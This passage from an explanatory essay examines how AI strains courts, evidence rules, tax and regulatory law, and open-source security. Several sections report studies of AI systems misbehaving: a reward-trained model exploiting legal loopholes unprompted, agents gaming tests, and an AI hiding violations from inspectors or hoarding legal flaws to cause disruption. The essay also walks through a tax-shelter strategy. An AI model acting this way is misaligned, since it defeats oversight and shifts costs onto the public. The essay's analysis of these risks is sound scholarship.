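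Arbel worries that courts will respond to rising volume as he argues they have in the past, by shrinking people's substantive rights. People who can finally afford to go to court may then find that the rights they came to enforce have narrowed and the procedures have become stricter. Such a court would have no visible backlog, and its statistics might look healthy. This seems more likely than a queue that grows until the system collapses, and harder to notice.

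Cheaper legal work could also reduce the demand for courts. As AI Frontiers' *Hyperlaw* notes, AI will help lawyers write more complete contracts that settle in advance who is responsible for what. Better contracts would not reduce civil rights suits, where the parties often have no contract.

### What courts can do about volume

The simplest remedy is to charge plaintiffs more, to replace the cost that AI removed. If the court in the earlier example raised its fee by $1,000, it would deter the person with a 5% chance of winning $10,000, but also the one with a 60% chance of winning $2,000. A refundable deposit works better. If, instead of raising the fee, the court collected a $1,000 deposit and returned it to plaintiffs who won, the first person would lose $855 on average by suing, while the second would still gain $395. But someone who doesn't have $1,000 could not sue unless the court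 waived the deposit, and then the deposit would no longer deter her. Among the flagged complaints, 27.3% already came with a fee waiver.

Punishment works against lies, such as invented precedents, but much less well against weak claims made honestly, since American law protects the right to bring them. Banning people who sue repeatedly would miss most of the new filers, because 79.4% of the flagged complaints came from people who did not appear earlier in Cohen-Sasson's sample.

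Triage, a quick early sort of cases by how much attention they need, seems more promising. Cohen-Sasson recommends it along with staff training and a careful trial of AI tools for courts. Standard forms would help, because a clerk can see at a glance that the date of an injury is missing from a form but could easily miss the omission in a fluent ten-page narrative. But triage saves time only if sorting a case takes much less work than handling it, and a hurried clerk may discard an odd but valid claim.

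Arbel would go further and build AI into the legal process. If AI halved the work in each case, the court in the queue example could close 200 cases a month, and could receive 190 with no more delay than it had at 90. This addresses the underlying problem because AI would reduce the work of checking filings as well as producing them. The gain is smaller if a judge still has to review every recommendation. Curl argues more generally that the speed of human decision-makers limits how far AI can accelerate the law without sacrificing oversight. Litigants can also adopt a new chatbot the day it appears, while courts have to work through procurement, ethics standards and worries about reliability.

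A reasonable compromise would let AI point out specific defects, such as a missing ground for federal jurisdiction, and give the plaintiff a chance to fix them before a judge reads the complaint. A mistake by the AI would then delay her case but not end it.

### Forged recordings

The rules for admitting evidence also relied on forgery being difficult. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers a recording needs only enough support for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from someone who was there is usually enough. That standard made sense when a convincing forgery took skill and equipment.

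In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, plaintiffs without a lawyer asked the court in March 2025 to rule for them without a trial. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had created or altered nine of their exhibits. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* describes the supposed witness in two videos as speaking in a monotone, without normal pauses, and with mouth movements that didn't match the words. The file data for one video suggested it was recorded on an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' explanation depended on features that only much newer iPhones have.

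Kolakowski dismissed the whole suit in September 2025. She considered fines too light and a referral for criminal prosecution too severe, according to PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference*. The forgery was so poor that a judge could see something was wrong just by watching it. Better forgeries would be harder to spot, so the number that courts catch is a poor guide to how many there are.

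*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a Texas case that suggests how far a good forgery could get. An informant gave federal prosecutors fabricated audiovisual material that was convincing enough to get someone indicted. The government later dropped the charges, but the fabrication did not come up at a public hearing until the informant's own sentencing for obstructing justice. It is still unknown whether AI produced the material. The case became more widely known because a judge mentioned it in a survey.

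That survey, which the Federal Judicial Center sent to federal judges in January 2026, is the best measure of the problem so far. Of the 931 judges who replied, 15 had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI), and most of those had seen it once. Such challenges are therefore rare in federal court, but the survey could not count forgeries that nobody questioned. It also left out state courts, which handle family disputes, and a Virginia judge has called such disputes a hotbed for fabricated images.

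### The liar's dividend

Forgeries also help people deny genuine evidence, because once everyone knows that a video can be faked, a guilty person can claim that a real one is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend." In *Huang v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash, the plaintiffs had a video of Elon Musk making claims about the safety of Tesla's Autopilot, which Tesla suggested might be a deepfake. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal cites this as an example of a baseless claim that displeased the judge, but finds that courts have handled such claims very inconsistently.

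Judges already have some ways to deal with unsupported claims that evidence is fake. They can exclude evidence that would only distract or confuse the jury. One federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked, because nothing connected it to the case. In another case, a court overturned a judgment for the defendant after the defence lawyer had told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Judges can restrain lawyers in these ways, but they cannot stop jurors from bringing their own doubts to court, and in a criminal trial a reasonable doubt is enough to acquit.

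### The proposed rules

American rule-makers have drafted two responses, and neither is in force. Proposed Rule 707 would cover evidence that openly comes from AI, such as a facial-recognition match presented by a technician who doesn't know how the system works. Such evidence would have to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The judiciary published a first version of the rule for public comment in August 2025. In May 2026 the committee responsible revised it and decided to consult technical experts before publishing it again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the earliest any version could take effect was more than three years away.

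The working draft of Rule 901(c) in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) addresses deepfakes. Someone who claims that AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The first requirement makes it harder to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, and the higher standard of proof in the second makes it harder for forgeries to reach a jury.

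Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, reported that it saw no need for the rule yet because courts had seen so few deepfakes. The committee planned to keep the text ready in case that changed. But according to a memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the rule could not have applied before December 2028 even if the committee had sent the draft out for comment that spring. The committee discussed deepfakes again in October, and by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI evidence, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Waiting for proof of harm is reasonable when a rule can follow quickly, but this one would probably take effect more than two years after the decision to act.

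### Why detectors are not enough

Software that spots fakes might seem to make new rules unnecessary. Suppose a detector catches 95% of forged recordings and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. How much a flag means depends on how common forgeries are. For 10,000 recordings:

| Share of recordings that are forged | Forged and flagged | Genuine but flagged | Chance that a flagged recording is forged |
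|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 30% | 2,850 | 350 | 89% |

If forgeries are rare, a judge who excluded every flagged recording would throw out about five genuine ones for each fake. Under draft Rule 901(c), most flagged recordings should still be admitted, since each is 84% likely to be authentic unless there is other evidence against it. The detector is more useful once someone has given a specific reason to doubt a recording, because forgeries are presumably far more common among recordings challenged in this way. That is another argument for the draft rule's initial hurdle.

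A detector may not stay this accurate. At the committee's October meeting, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said people already cannot tell media made by recent models from the real thing. Brinsa points out that both have worked on systems for labelling AI content, which would become more valuable if detection failed, but he thinks their warning is honest. If a detector caught only 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged 40% of genuine recordings, only 39% of the recordings it flagged would be fake, even if 30% of all recordings were.

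### Provenance, witnesses and time

Courts can also ask where a recording came from. A guide for American judges suggests asking who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what else supports it. Daniel Capra, the committee's adviser, has listed eight kinds of fact that could justify an inquiry. By Brinsa's count, at most two of them concern what a person can see or hear in the item. The others include a missing original file, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who held it.

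Cameras could make recordings easier to authenticate by attaching a digital signature to each one, which would no longer match if anyone changed the file. But someone can still get a valid signature for a fake by playing it on a screen and filming it with a signing camera. Signatures also favour whoever keeps good records. A landlord with a managed security system could prove the history of his video, while a tenant whose neighbour forwarded her a clip could not.

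False witnesses are harder to produce in large numbers than forged files. A person who swears that she made a recording has to explain when and why, answer the other side's questions and risk prison if she is lying. But according to the draft rule's note, a good fake may fool an honest witness, so her word alone would not normally meet the higher standard. A very capable AI could also forge the emails and timestamps around a recording to make its history look authentic. It would have more trouble falsifying records held by someone outside the dispute, such as a phone company, unless it could break into them.

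All this checking takes court time. If one case in ten needed an authenticity hearing that doubled the work on that case, the court in the queue example could close only 91 cases a month, and the average time would again rise from three days to 33. So the courts with the most filings would be the least able to examine evidence. Forgery seems unlikely to decide many large commercial trials, because both sides can pay forensic experts. The danger is greater in short hearings without lawyers. Erica Yew, a California judge quoted in the committee's memo, warns that forged audio could easily win someone a protective order. She suspects that fake evidence is already much more common than publicly reported.

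## Finding loopholes faster than rules can be repaired

AI could also help people gain an advantage legally by finding loopholes, which are moves that the rules permit but that their makers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. In 2017, for example, the US Congress capped the income-tax deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, and some homeowners paid their 2018 property taxes early to avoid the cap. Hiding income would not have been a loophole, because it is illegal. A good-faith dispute over whether a converted garage counts as a home office would not be one either, because the law is unclear and either answer might suit what Congress wanted.

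These categories overlap in practice. Just before the end of 2017, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, ruled that paying early mostly did not work, so the loophole had never existed for many homeowners. American tax advisers distinguish between a "viable" strategy, which has a reasonable basis in law and may escape penalties, and a "correct" one, which would survive in court. Many strategies are viable but not correct, and people who use them hope not to be audited. Lawmakers' intentions can also be unclear, since lobbyists sometimes get a tax break into a bill without most legislators noticing.

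### Schneier's argument

The security technologist Bruce Schneier set out the case for concern in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He compares laws to software, which always contains bugs. Some are mistakes that nobody can profit from. Because of a typo, the 2017 tax act treated military death benefits as earned income, which left some bereaved families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Others are vulnerabilities that people can exploit, such as the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a loophole created by the way several countries' laws interacted. Companies such as Google and Apple exploited it by using Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to move profits to countries with little or no tax.

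Interactions like this are hard for people to find. A thousand legal provisions form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Until now, finding the few combinations worth exploiting has taken expertise, time, creativity and luck. Schneier expected AI to remove those limits and perhaps find thousands of tax loopholes. He thought no existing government could deal with even hundreds of new ones at once. He also expected the rich and powerful to benefit most, because they would pay for the search.

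AI might also exploit a loophole that nobody asked it to find. Schneier considers this more dangerous because people might never notice. He gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to reduce emissions only during official tests. The engineers knew they were cheating, but an AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might find the same trick without anyone realising.

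In 2021 Schneier thought that ambiguous language would protect most laws for some time, because AI needed rules in a form computers could process. Language models have since weakened that protection. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier 2026) quotes researchers who used these models to find a "substantial number" of apparently unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law. The researchers published only examples they thought would do no serious harm, so outsiders can't easily judge how bad the others are.

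### Tests on tax shelters

The most careful tests concern American tax law. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (Blair-Stanek et al., 2023) describes the goal of building "Shelter Check", an AI that would let the IRS, Congress and courts find tax-avoidance strategies before accountants and lawyers do. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reconstructed 36 real strategies, most of them from the IRS's public list of abusive schemes. Two models were given the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy in each case. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview fully worked, compared with 7 from Claude 3.5.

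One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), the researchers' article about it, calls it the first that an AI is publicly known to have created. The strategy uses a common trust fund, which pools several investors' money, and a straddle, a pair of bets where one gains whatever the other loses. Suppose one bet gains $1 million, the other loses $1 million, and the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund. The fund closes the losing bet, which gives her a $900,000 loss for tax purposes. The other investors then put in enough money to reduce her share to 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, and she reports only $100,000 of the gain. She can deduct a net loss of $800,000, although the two bets together lost nothing.

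The models were much worse at checking strategies. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could not work. Three newer models still called between 12 and 20 of the broken versions viable, and their grades for AI-written strategies agreed poorly with the expert's. Someone searching for loopholes would therefore still need a human expert to check the results.

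The search may still be worth the money. A quarter of the two models' strategies fully worked. If a lawyer charging $1,000 an hour needed nine hours to check each strategy, finding one that worked would cost about $36,000, which is little to a company that could save millions. This estimate is rough, and it assumes that the client already has a promising set of legal texts, as the models did in the test. But o1-preview is more than two years old, and current models are probably better at both finding strategies and checking them.

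### Loopholes that nobody asked for

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested Schneier's worry about AI exploiting loopholes unprompted. They rebuilt 32 real sets of rules as simulations, leaving out the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a model by rewarding plans that scored well, without telling it to look for loopholes. Its plans exploited 61% of those loopholes. In a simulation of airline ticketing, it recommended "hidden-city" tickets, where a traveller books a cheaper flight that connects through her real destination and gets off there.

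The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the same model found 54% of the gaps without training when it made the same number of attempts. It may have read about them, since hidden-city tickets are a famous trick. More worryingly, the model kept finding loopholes throughout five simulations that ran for 100 rounds, even though another AI wrote a new rule against each loophole it exploited. Many of these rules banned the wording of a trick but left the underlying method available. Human drafters might write better rules, but they would have less time for each repair.

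### Discovery and repair

A loophole is open if somebody has found it and nobody has closed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that tax advisers find 20 a year and the authorities take four years on average to close each one. The number of open loopholes then levels off at 80:

open loopholes = number found per year × average years to repair

If AI raises the number of loopholes found to 200 a year and each still takes four years to close, the number of open loopholes levels off at 800. To keep it at 80, the authorities would have to close each loophole in less than five months.

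Either way, the authorities would eventually have to make 200 repairs a year. If they can manage only 30, the number of open loopholes grows by 170 a year and reaches 1,700 after ten years. Using AI to double the repairs to 60 a year only reduces that total to 1,400.

The pile of unrepaired loopholes would eventually stop growing if existing law had a limited number of them. Suppose there are 2,000, and AI finds a tenth of the remaining ones each year, which means 200 in the first year, 180 in the second, and so on. With 60 repairs a year, the number found but not yet repaired peaks at about 715 after 12 years and falls to zero after about 33. Schneier similarly expects defence to win in the end, after a dangerous transition. But the calculation assumes that neither repairs nor new laws create loopholes. If every two repairs opened one new loophole, the authorities would need 4,000 repairs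 instead of 2,000, and if every repair opened one, they would never finish.

### Why repair is slow

AI could help repair rules by searching for conflicts between laws, drafting amendments and spotting unusual tax returns. But people still have to approve the changes, and they face lobbying from those who profit from the loopholes.

Liu and colleagues trace how long it has taken to repair the US Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984, which governs competition from generic drugs. Drug companies could delay a cheaper rival with repeated 30-month waiting periods until Congress limited them to one in 2003. Some also paid rivals to stay out of the market, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that those deals could be challenged under competition law. Bills against "product hopping", where a company moves patients to a slightly changed drug to avoid competition, have still not become law.

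Agencies can act faster than legislatures, but they have to follow procedures too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites research from 1992 which found that a build-up of required steps had slowed American rulemaking and discouraged agencies from updating their rules. According to the same research, switching to less formal methods could make agencies less accountable and their decisions more arbitrary.

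Courts can close a loophole only when someone brings a case, usually years after people started using it. If a high court upholds a scheme, precedent requires lower courts to allow it, and if it rejects one, advisers can look for a variation that the ruling does not cover. Sometimes no authority acts. Schneier observes in *Hacking the Tax Code* (Schneier on Security) that many tax loopholes have slowly become normal practice.

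Some legal flaws do damage as soon as anyone notices them. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) gives an example from Australia, where the constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, Australians realised that several members of parliament might be ineligible under this rule. The deputy prime minister lost his position, the government's majority was in danger, and the crisis took about 18 months to resolve. Sadler and Sherburn worry that an AI could collect such flaws and reveal them when disruption would help it most. When they tested six models from early 2025 on flaws they had hidden in real statutes, the best model found only 10%.

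### AI as subject, user and maker of law

So far, AI has been a tool for people who want to exploit or repair the law. Kolt considers AI agents that act largely on their own, and gives them three roles. He imagines a startup whose founder hands most of the work to such agents. One agent collects data from websites and may break the sites' terms of use. Whatever its formal status, it is in practice a subject of law, because its actions either comply with the law or violate it. An agent that signs a contract to buy data, or seeks a refund when the data never arrives, is a consumer of law.

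AI agents can also write and enforce laws. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has said it plans to do so nationally. Kolt points out that an agent that helps write the rules it has to follow could make them lenient. Most agents also rely on a few models and may share those models' flaws. If one model drafts a bill and a closely related model reviews it, both could miss the same loophole.

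Penalties do little to stop an agent from exploiting loopholes, because doing so breaks no rule. Kolt's alternative comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that people in a healthy legal system treat the law as a standard for their own conduct as well as a source of punishment. An AI agent built to treat the law this way might respect a law's purpose and not exploit its loopholes. Kolt says this would be hard to achieve. AI agents often find ways to score well on a test without doing what it is meant to measure, and a superhuman agent might hide its violations from human inspectors.

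He also sees four threats to the rule of law, based partly on Fuller's later writing:

- Rules could change so fast that people don't know what the law is.
- AI judges could give reasons that people cannot understand.
- Laws could demand precautions that only an AI could take.
- Rules that adjust to each situation in real time would no longer be general or public, and Kolt thinks they would amount to arbitrary power.

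Loopholes are harder to deal with because frequent changes threaten the law's stability. An authority that closed all 200 loopholes discovered each year in the example would change the tax law almost four times a week, and people would probably need an AI just to know what they owed.

### Perfect enforcement

AI could also make it possible to detect and punish every violation, however small, which Kolt calls "perfect enforcement". Officials now miss many violations because they have limited time and information. Perfect enforcement would stop tax evasion, which is illegal, but not the use of loopholes. People who can no longer get away with evasion might look for loopholes instead.

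Kolt's main concern is that perfect enforcement could block reform. Civil disobedience, where people openly break a law they consider unjust, would become much harder. Even people hoping to challenge a law in court might be penalized before they could make their case. Whoever controlled the enforcement agents could also choose which laws to enforce, and an authoritarian government could use them against dissent. People often discover that a law is bad when someone resists it, so perfect enforcement might slow the repair of bad laws.

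This is an argument about what could happen, without evidence of how likely it is. A legislature could reduce the danger by suspending penalties while a court considers a challenge. A government that wanted to silence its critics would not do that, so the argument is most convincing where courts are already weak.

One objection Kolt raises to his own wider argument is that law has long governed corporations and governments, which are more capable than any individual. He calls law's record with them mixed. Corporations have also shaped the laws meant to control them, and he fears that AI agents could do the same until people can no longer understand the legal system or take part in it.

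### Rules about purpose

Legislators can address many tax loopholes at once with a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority ignore an arrangement that follows the letter of the law but abuses it to avoid tax. Britain, Canada and Australia have such rules. Courts can do something similar through purposive interpretation, which means reading a law in light of its purpose. The German researchers whom Schneier quotes believe that courts already deal with most exploits through interpretation.

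A simulation offers some support for this approach. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) modelled 80 firms that learn by trial and error which behaviour is most profitable. When the rules were easier for computers to read, the share of firms operating just inside the legal limit rose from 37% to 41%, and harm to consumers rose by about 15%. Regular updates to the rules barely changed how many firms stayed close to the limit. Harm fell almost to its original level when the regulator also randomised its audits and could step in whenever outcomes looked harmful, even if a firm had complied. The power to step in accounted for most of the improvement. The model assumes that operating close to the limit is cheaper, so it shows how a rule about outcomes might work rather than how real firms behave.

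These approaches can deal with loopholes that nobody has found yet, but an official still has to notice each scheme and may have to defend the decision in court. If AI produced thousands of schemes, audits and hearings would become the bottleneck. A superhuman advocate might also find a respectable purpose for almost any scheme. Honest taxpayers would find it harder to tell from the text of the law what they are allowed to do.

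### Testing laws before they pass

The technology that finds loopholes could also check a bill before it becomes law. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, translated tax rules into computer code and let simulated taxpayers search for ways around them. They exposed a loophole in a test case and say that, given enough computing power, every new law could go through a similar public test. The main bottleneck is that language models still make too many mistakes when they turn legal text into code. Liu and colleagues skip this step by giving their model the ordinary text, but they want experts to check what it finds.

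Testing is useful only if legislators have time to act on the results. Congress passed the 2017 tax act so quickly that parts of it were handwritten and nobody had time to proofread it. If Congress passed a bill unchanged after a list of its loopholes was published, the list would help people who want to use them. Existing laws are a harder problem, because people can exploit a flaw as soon as someone finds it.

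*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to combine these measures. It divides society's responses to a harmful use of AI into avoiding the use, defending against the first harm, and remedying the damage afterwards. For tax loopholes, governments could penalise people who sell abusive schemes to avoid some of the use, adopt an anti-avoidance rule as a defence, and recover lost tax as a remedy. The paper also describes a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses and measuring whether they work. It warns that AI may create problems faster than institutions can complete this cycle, and notes that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

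They also suggest giving defenders the most capable AI before comparable systems are widely available. A tax agency could use a new model to search the law for loopholes before the model's public release. A few months' head start would rarely be enough to pass a law, but it could be enough to issue an official ruling like the one on property taxes in 2017.

Another response is to write fewer detailed rules. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that the best legal systems don't try to plan for every contingency, and that rules tailored to a technology can make the law less adaptable and less coherent. Each new exception can also interact with every existing rule, so a long series of repairs may create more loopholes than it closes.

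### Which rules are most exposed?

Rules are most vulnerable to loopholes when there are many of them, they interact in precise ways, a lot of money depends on them, and only a legislature can change them. Tax law fits this description best, followed closely by financial regulation, where Schneier expected AI to find loopholes first because the rules are designed for calculation. In both fields, AI will probably make good loopholes cheaper and more common over the next few years. The tax system seems unlikely to collapse, because a loophole that costs a government enough will usually get its attention, but the tax burden could shift further towards people who cannot use loopholes.

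Broad standards, such as the duty to take reasonable care or act in good faith, are less vulnerable to loopholes because a judge can reject a clever scheme without waiting for a new law. Schneier notes that flexible norms also leave more room for interpretation. But a litigant still has to persuade a judge to accept a favorable interpretation, so superhuman advocacy is a greater danger to these standards than loopholes are. Private rules are often the easiest to repair, since a shop that finds a flaw in its returns policy can change it the same day.

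Constitutions and election laws have fewer rules to search, but their loopholes can do more damage and last longer. Gerrymandering, in which politicians draw electoral districts to favour their own party, is an old example. AI could help design such districts, and the legislators who benefit are often the ones who would have to change the rules.

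## Contests where both sides already use AI

The race between finding flaws and repairing them is further along in software than in tax law. Hackers and defenders both use AI. So do many people who comment on proposed regulations, some of the officials who read those comments, and political campaigns. These contests give some early evidence on whether balance returns when both sides have AI.

### Software security

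A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers meant to prevent, such as reading other people's files. The attackers include criminals, governments and people who hack for fun. The defenders are the software's makers, who write repairs called patches, and everyone who has to install them. Whether an attack succeeds doesn't depend on persuading a judge.

The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the 2026 discoveries to people searching with AI. Yet the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

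That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the total is growing and a steady share of it therefore means a growing number. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025 and 1,363 in 2026 by mid-November, about 50% more. Most of the 2026 additions seem to have come after June, since *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives the company's count for the first half of the year as only 495. If the counts are comparable, attackers were exploiting new flaws more than twice as fast after June as before.

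The total number of registered flaws is also a poor basis for comparison. More organisations can now register flaws, which is a large part of why Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, does not divide the number exploited by the total. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) also reports that some organisations have been filling in old records. The share of flaws exploited could therefore stay low even while attackers did better. The number of exploited flaws is a better measure, though it does not show how many victims each flaw claimed.

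### What attackers have gained

The clearest gain for attackers is speed. Garrity found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. An analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, quoted by Carrier Management (2026), said the average time to exploit a flaw had dropped from 72 hours to 24. The two sets of figures must measure different things, but both show attackers exploiting flaws sooner.

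Attackers do not seem to be beating defenders to new flaws. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reported that Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI on flaws that defenders have already announced. An AI can compare the versions of a program before and after a patch to locate the flaw and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. In one case, a security firm's AI agent discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of hackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement, and five more were doing so by the end of the week. The discovery protected only the customers who patched quickly.

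In one exception, Google says it caught hackers who had used an AI model to find an unknown flaw and were planning to exploit it on a large scale. Google may have stopped the operation before it began, according to the Fortune report reproduced in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

Google's count of exploited flaws, which is much narrower than VulnCheck's, has also risen. Greig reports 127 in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

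AI probably does not fully explain the rise in exploited flaws. A third of the flaws exploited in the first half of the year were in systems for managing websites, which hackers have long targeted. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in earlier half-years. They had exploited only 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, so these flaws were no more dangerous than others.

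### Where defenders lag

Defenders can fall behind on patching without attackers gaining anything, if nobody exploits the unpatched flaws. The best public record of such a backlog comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic has given selected organisations access to its Mythos model since April 2026 to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and publishes a running count of the flaws it reports to their maintainers, who are often volunteers. The November figures in the table come from the dashboard of Anthropic (2026), and the May figures come from a copy posted to a mailing list at Openwall (2026).

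| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers are patching a larger share of the flaws than in May, but the number of unpatched ones has tripled. The real backlog could be smaller, because Anthropic forwarded 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and some may be false alarms. It could also be much larger, because outside firms have reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws that Anthropic's models have produced, and they confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. Anthropic says this human review limits the whole process.

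VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It relies on Anthropic's ledger, a more detailed list that marks only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in early September. Over the same two months, the number of patched flaws on the dashboard rose by 208, from the 421 that VulnCheck noted in September to 629, so the ledger seems to be a poor guide to the pace of repair. VulnCheck also took the many duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many of them duplicated Anthropic's own findings.

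Neither count includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Companies with paid engineers appear to be coping much better. Anthropic reported that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches, and Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that AI had helped find in one version of Firefox. So the shortage seems to be of people who can check and repair code, and money can partly solve it.

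A patch protects users only once they install it. A June 2026 rule gives US federal agencies three days to do so in the worst cases. A small firm with no security staff may take months, which is longer than attackers now need to exploit the flaw.

### Does AI favour the defender?

Garrity thinks that, for now, giving defenders advanced models helps them more than it helps attackers. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026), a Google executive expects a risky transition, after which software will be harder to attack than ever because developers will use AI to find flaws as they write code. Both work for companies that sell security products, but that would more likely lead them to exaggerate the danger than to play it down.

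In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that hacking favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, and examined how AI would affect each. For example, an attacker needs only one success and can choose when and where to strike, while a defender designs the system, can watch everything that happens in it, and can recover from a break-in. Lohn concluded that AI would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and that no single answer covers every kind of attacker and target.

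The 2026 figures fit that conclusion. Large software companies may well be safer than they were, because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it. Volunteer projects and anyone slow to patch are probably worse off.

### A small project under a flood of reports

The open-source program curl transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations. Anyone can report a suspected flaw to its security team. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, project leader Daniel Stenberg (2025) writes that the team had seven people in September 2025 and received three or four reports a week. Those who send reports are not attackers, and most want to help or to earn credit. But the team has to judge every claim as well as defend the program, much as a court has to read every complaint.

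Early AI-written reports were mostly nonsense, and some described crashes in functions that did not exist. Since 2019, curl had paid over $100,000 in rewards for 87 confirmed flaws. Stenberg stopped the payments at the end of January 2026 to discourage people from sending junk reports.

The junk reports stopped, but many others kept arriving. By May the team was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and the reports were better than ever, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026). In his weekly update of 24 October 2026, Stenberg noted that about ten a day had arrived for several days that month. Losing the reward probably put some people off, but AI had also improved. On one academic test, language models went from finding under 20% of flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding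 service for open-source software* (2026).

Better reports are harder to deal with than junk. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg explains that ignoring accurate reports would leave curl's users exposed. Yet only about 15% to 16% of reports turned out to describe real security flaws, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg said that the AI tools are good at finding bugs but weak at understanding which ones matter for security. He also said that each report takes hours or days to assess, while the repair is usually quick. If assessment took four hours on average, four reports a week would take 16 hours, while ten a day would take 40 hours a day, or five people working full time.

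In response, the team has handled minor flaws in public since 26 October 2026, so that outsiders can help to assess and fix them, and has kept only serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg says that over 90% of reports in recent years fell below the "high" severity level, so this change moves most of the work into the open. It also gives attackers early notice of minor flaws, which the team accepts because the workload would otherwise nearly overwhelm it. The team now also limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time.

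Ten days after the rule change, an Anthropic scanner that the project had signed up for sent 45 claimed flaws in one email. The scanner rated 44 of them as low severity and one as medium, Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). By VulnCheck's count a few days later, the team had published 34 of the reports. It had judged that 19 of those were not security flaws, accepted six as minor security flaws and not yet assessed the other nine.

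AI has also made curl safer. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 of its published flaws, more than any other group has found. They also wrote dozens of improvements to the code. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits them with helping the project repair flaws faster than ever. Skilled people at Aisle checked the AI's findings before sending them, which left less of that work to the seven people at curl. A court could ask litigants for similar checks, but a person without a lawyer has nobody to do them.

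### AI comments and AI readers

Before American agencies adopt a regulation, they usually have to invite public comments and consider them. Companies and campaigners compete to influence the agency's decision. Schneier and Nathan Sanders described this contest as an arms race in *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, published on Schneier on Security in February 2026. Officials can easily dismiss general comments and pay more attention to specific ones, but most people don't have time to learn the details of a proposed rule. AI can supply those details, so agencies receive more and longer comments, and use AI to read them.

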